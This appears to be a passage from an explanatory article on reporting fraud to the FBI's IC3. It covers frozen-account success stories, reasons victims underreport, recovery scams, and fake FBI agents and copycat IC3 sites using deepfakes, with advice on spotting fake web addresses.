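Two linked cases from 2025 support him. In March, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after getting a fake email that appeared to come from the title company. The person filed a complaint, and the Recovery Asset Team had the account frozen. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze that followed the Missouri complaint, the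 receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank was able to recall it.

Complaints can also persuade police to act. Victims' reports tied more than $48.7 million in losses to a network near New Delhi that ran fake tech support and government calls. The FBI says that total encouraged Indian investigators to pursue the call center. They raided it in December 2025 and arrested six people. In San Diego, complaints helped the FBI identify more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims of another network, which had taken more than $40 million.

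The FBI chose these examples because they went well. Most people who file will probably never learn whether their complaint helped, and they have to accept on the form that IC3 won't contact them. The annual report doesn't give the share of complaints that lead to an investigation. Still, filing takes about an hour, and an account number that seems useless to one victim may connect dozens of cases. For the same reason, the FBI also wants reports from people who lost nothing.

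### Why victims don't report

The security company SOCRadar says people don't report cybercrime because they are embarrassed, don't realize they were targeted, or assume reporting won't help. Embarrassment can be especially strong when the scam involves sex or romance. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from reporting sextortion, and some victims are children who would have to tell a parent.

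Scammers also discourage reporting, since someone who believes a fake official's story about an arrest warrant is unlikely to go to the police. The reporting form must put some people off too, particularly older people who do everything on a phone.

Victims who believe that reporting won't get their money back are often right. Promising refunds is therefore a bad way to encourage reporting, since most victims would feel cheated again. It would be more honest to tell them that fast reports of bank transfers sometimes save the money, and that late reports mainly help other people. Better feedback might also encourage reporting. Even an automatic message that a complaint matched three others would show the victim that somebody had used it.

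Underreporting also makes the $893 million total less reliable, but it harms investigations more immediately, because a bank can't freeze an account nobody has reported.

### Recovery scams

Recovery scammers target victims who want their money back, then take a fee and return nothing. In 2025 the FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams that mentioned cryptocurrency, with reported losses of $1.4 billion. That sum may include what victims lost in the original scam, so the amount lost to the recovery scams alone is unclear.

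The scammer may pose as a lawyer, investigator or hacker. Malwarebytes' *FBI issues warning as scammers target victims of crime* quotes one who wanted payment in bitcoin for "extractor software" that would supposedly recover the money. Others ask for processing fees or tax clearance, or try to get the victim's bank details and the private keys that control a cryptocurrency wallet.

In an August 2025 alert, the FBI described fake law firms whose callers know the exact amounts and dates of a victim's earlier transfers. These details make the callers seem official, but the original scammers would know them too and could sell them. The callers may claim that the victim's name is on a government list, or that the money is waiting in a foreign bank. The victim then joins a WhatsApp group with supposed lawyers and bankers and is told to pay "bank fees" to release the money. Some callers cite an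 "International Financial Trading Commission", which doesn't exist.

The FBI suggests asking a lawyer who offers to recover lost money for a video call or a photo of their license. AI can now fake both, so it is safer to call the lawyer back on the number listed by the state bar. The FBI's rules about money are more reliable. *Increase in Companies Falsely Claiming an Ability to Recover Funds* explains that no law firm is an official partner of the US government and that law enforcement doesn't charge victims for an investigation. It is best to ignore anyone who asks for an upfront fee to recover stolen cryptocurrency.

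### Fake FBI agents and copies of the IC3 website

The most awkward problem with the June guidance is that it sends victims to IC3, a website that scammers imitate. The previous September, the FBI (2025) had warned in alert I-091925 about copies of the site. The copies used addresses with different spellings or endings, and could collect a visitor's name, home address, phone number and banking information. Neither The Independent nor Malwarebytes mentioned them when telling readers in June to report to IC3.

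On 20 July 2026 the FBI issued alert I-072026, which updated an April 2025 warning about scammers posing as IC3. The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *FBI renews warning on AI-generated deepfakes impersonating law enforcement* (2026), calls AI video the most significant change since the 2025 warning. The FBI describes two schemes.

In one scheme, a victim who suspects a scam warns the scammers of a planned report to the FBI. Someone posing as an FBI agent then contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger and Telegram with a link to "update" the IC3 report. The link may contain malicious code or be used to collect more financial details. Victims should therefore cut off contact without mentioning the report.

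In the second, a deepfake of a senior FBI leader on social media urges people to file complaints on a copy of the IC3 site. The real FBI gives almost the same advice, so only the web address in the message looks wrong.

The copy looks much like the original, but differs from it in several ways:

- Its form has one step, while the real one has seven.
- It asks only for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. The real form also asks about individual payments.
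- Every other link leads back to the home page.
- It promises that someone will be in touch, while the real form says IC3 won't contact the person.

Those five details would be of little use for tracing money, but scammers could use them to list targets for a recovery scam and how much money each one had to lose. A tired victim may also find the short form more convincing than the real one because it is much easier to fill in.

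The FBI's main rules are to type www.ic3.gov directly into the address bar, avoid "sponsored" search results, and check that the address ends in .gov. IC3 has no social media accounts. It never charges for recovering money or refers people to a company that does. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) includes these rules. They would have been a useful addition to the June articles.

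The FBI tells people to avoid links that differ from www.ic3.gov, but some of its own pages have different addresses. The real complaint form is at complaint.ic3.gov, and the address of the page for the $225 million seizure has a prefix of random-looking letters and numbers. The end of the site's name, just before the first single slash, shows who owns the site. A name ending in ".ic3.gov" belongs to the FBI, while "ic3.gov.example.com" belongs to whoever owns example.com.

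Victims may also get a genuine call, email or letter after filing. IC3 doesn't contact people itself, but agents from a local FBI office may if they need more information. The FBI or Justice Department may also email or write to people about seized money. Victims can use the call-back check here too, by calling the local field office's published number.
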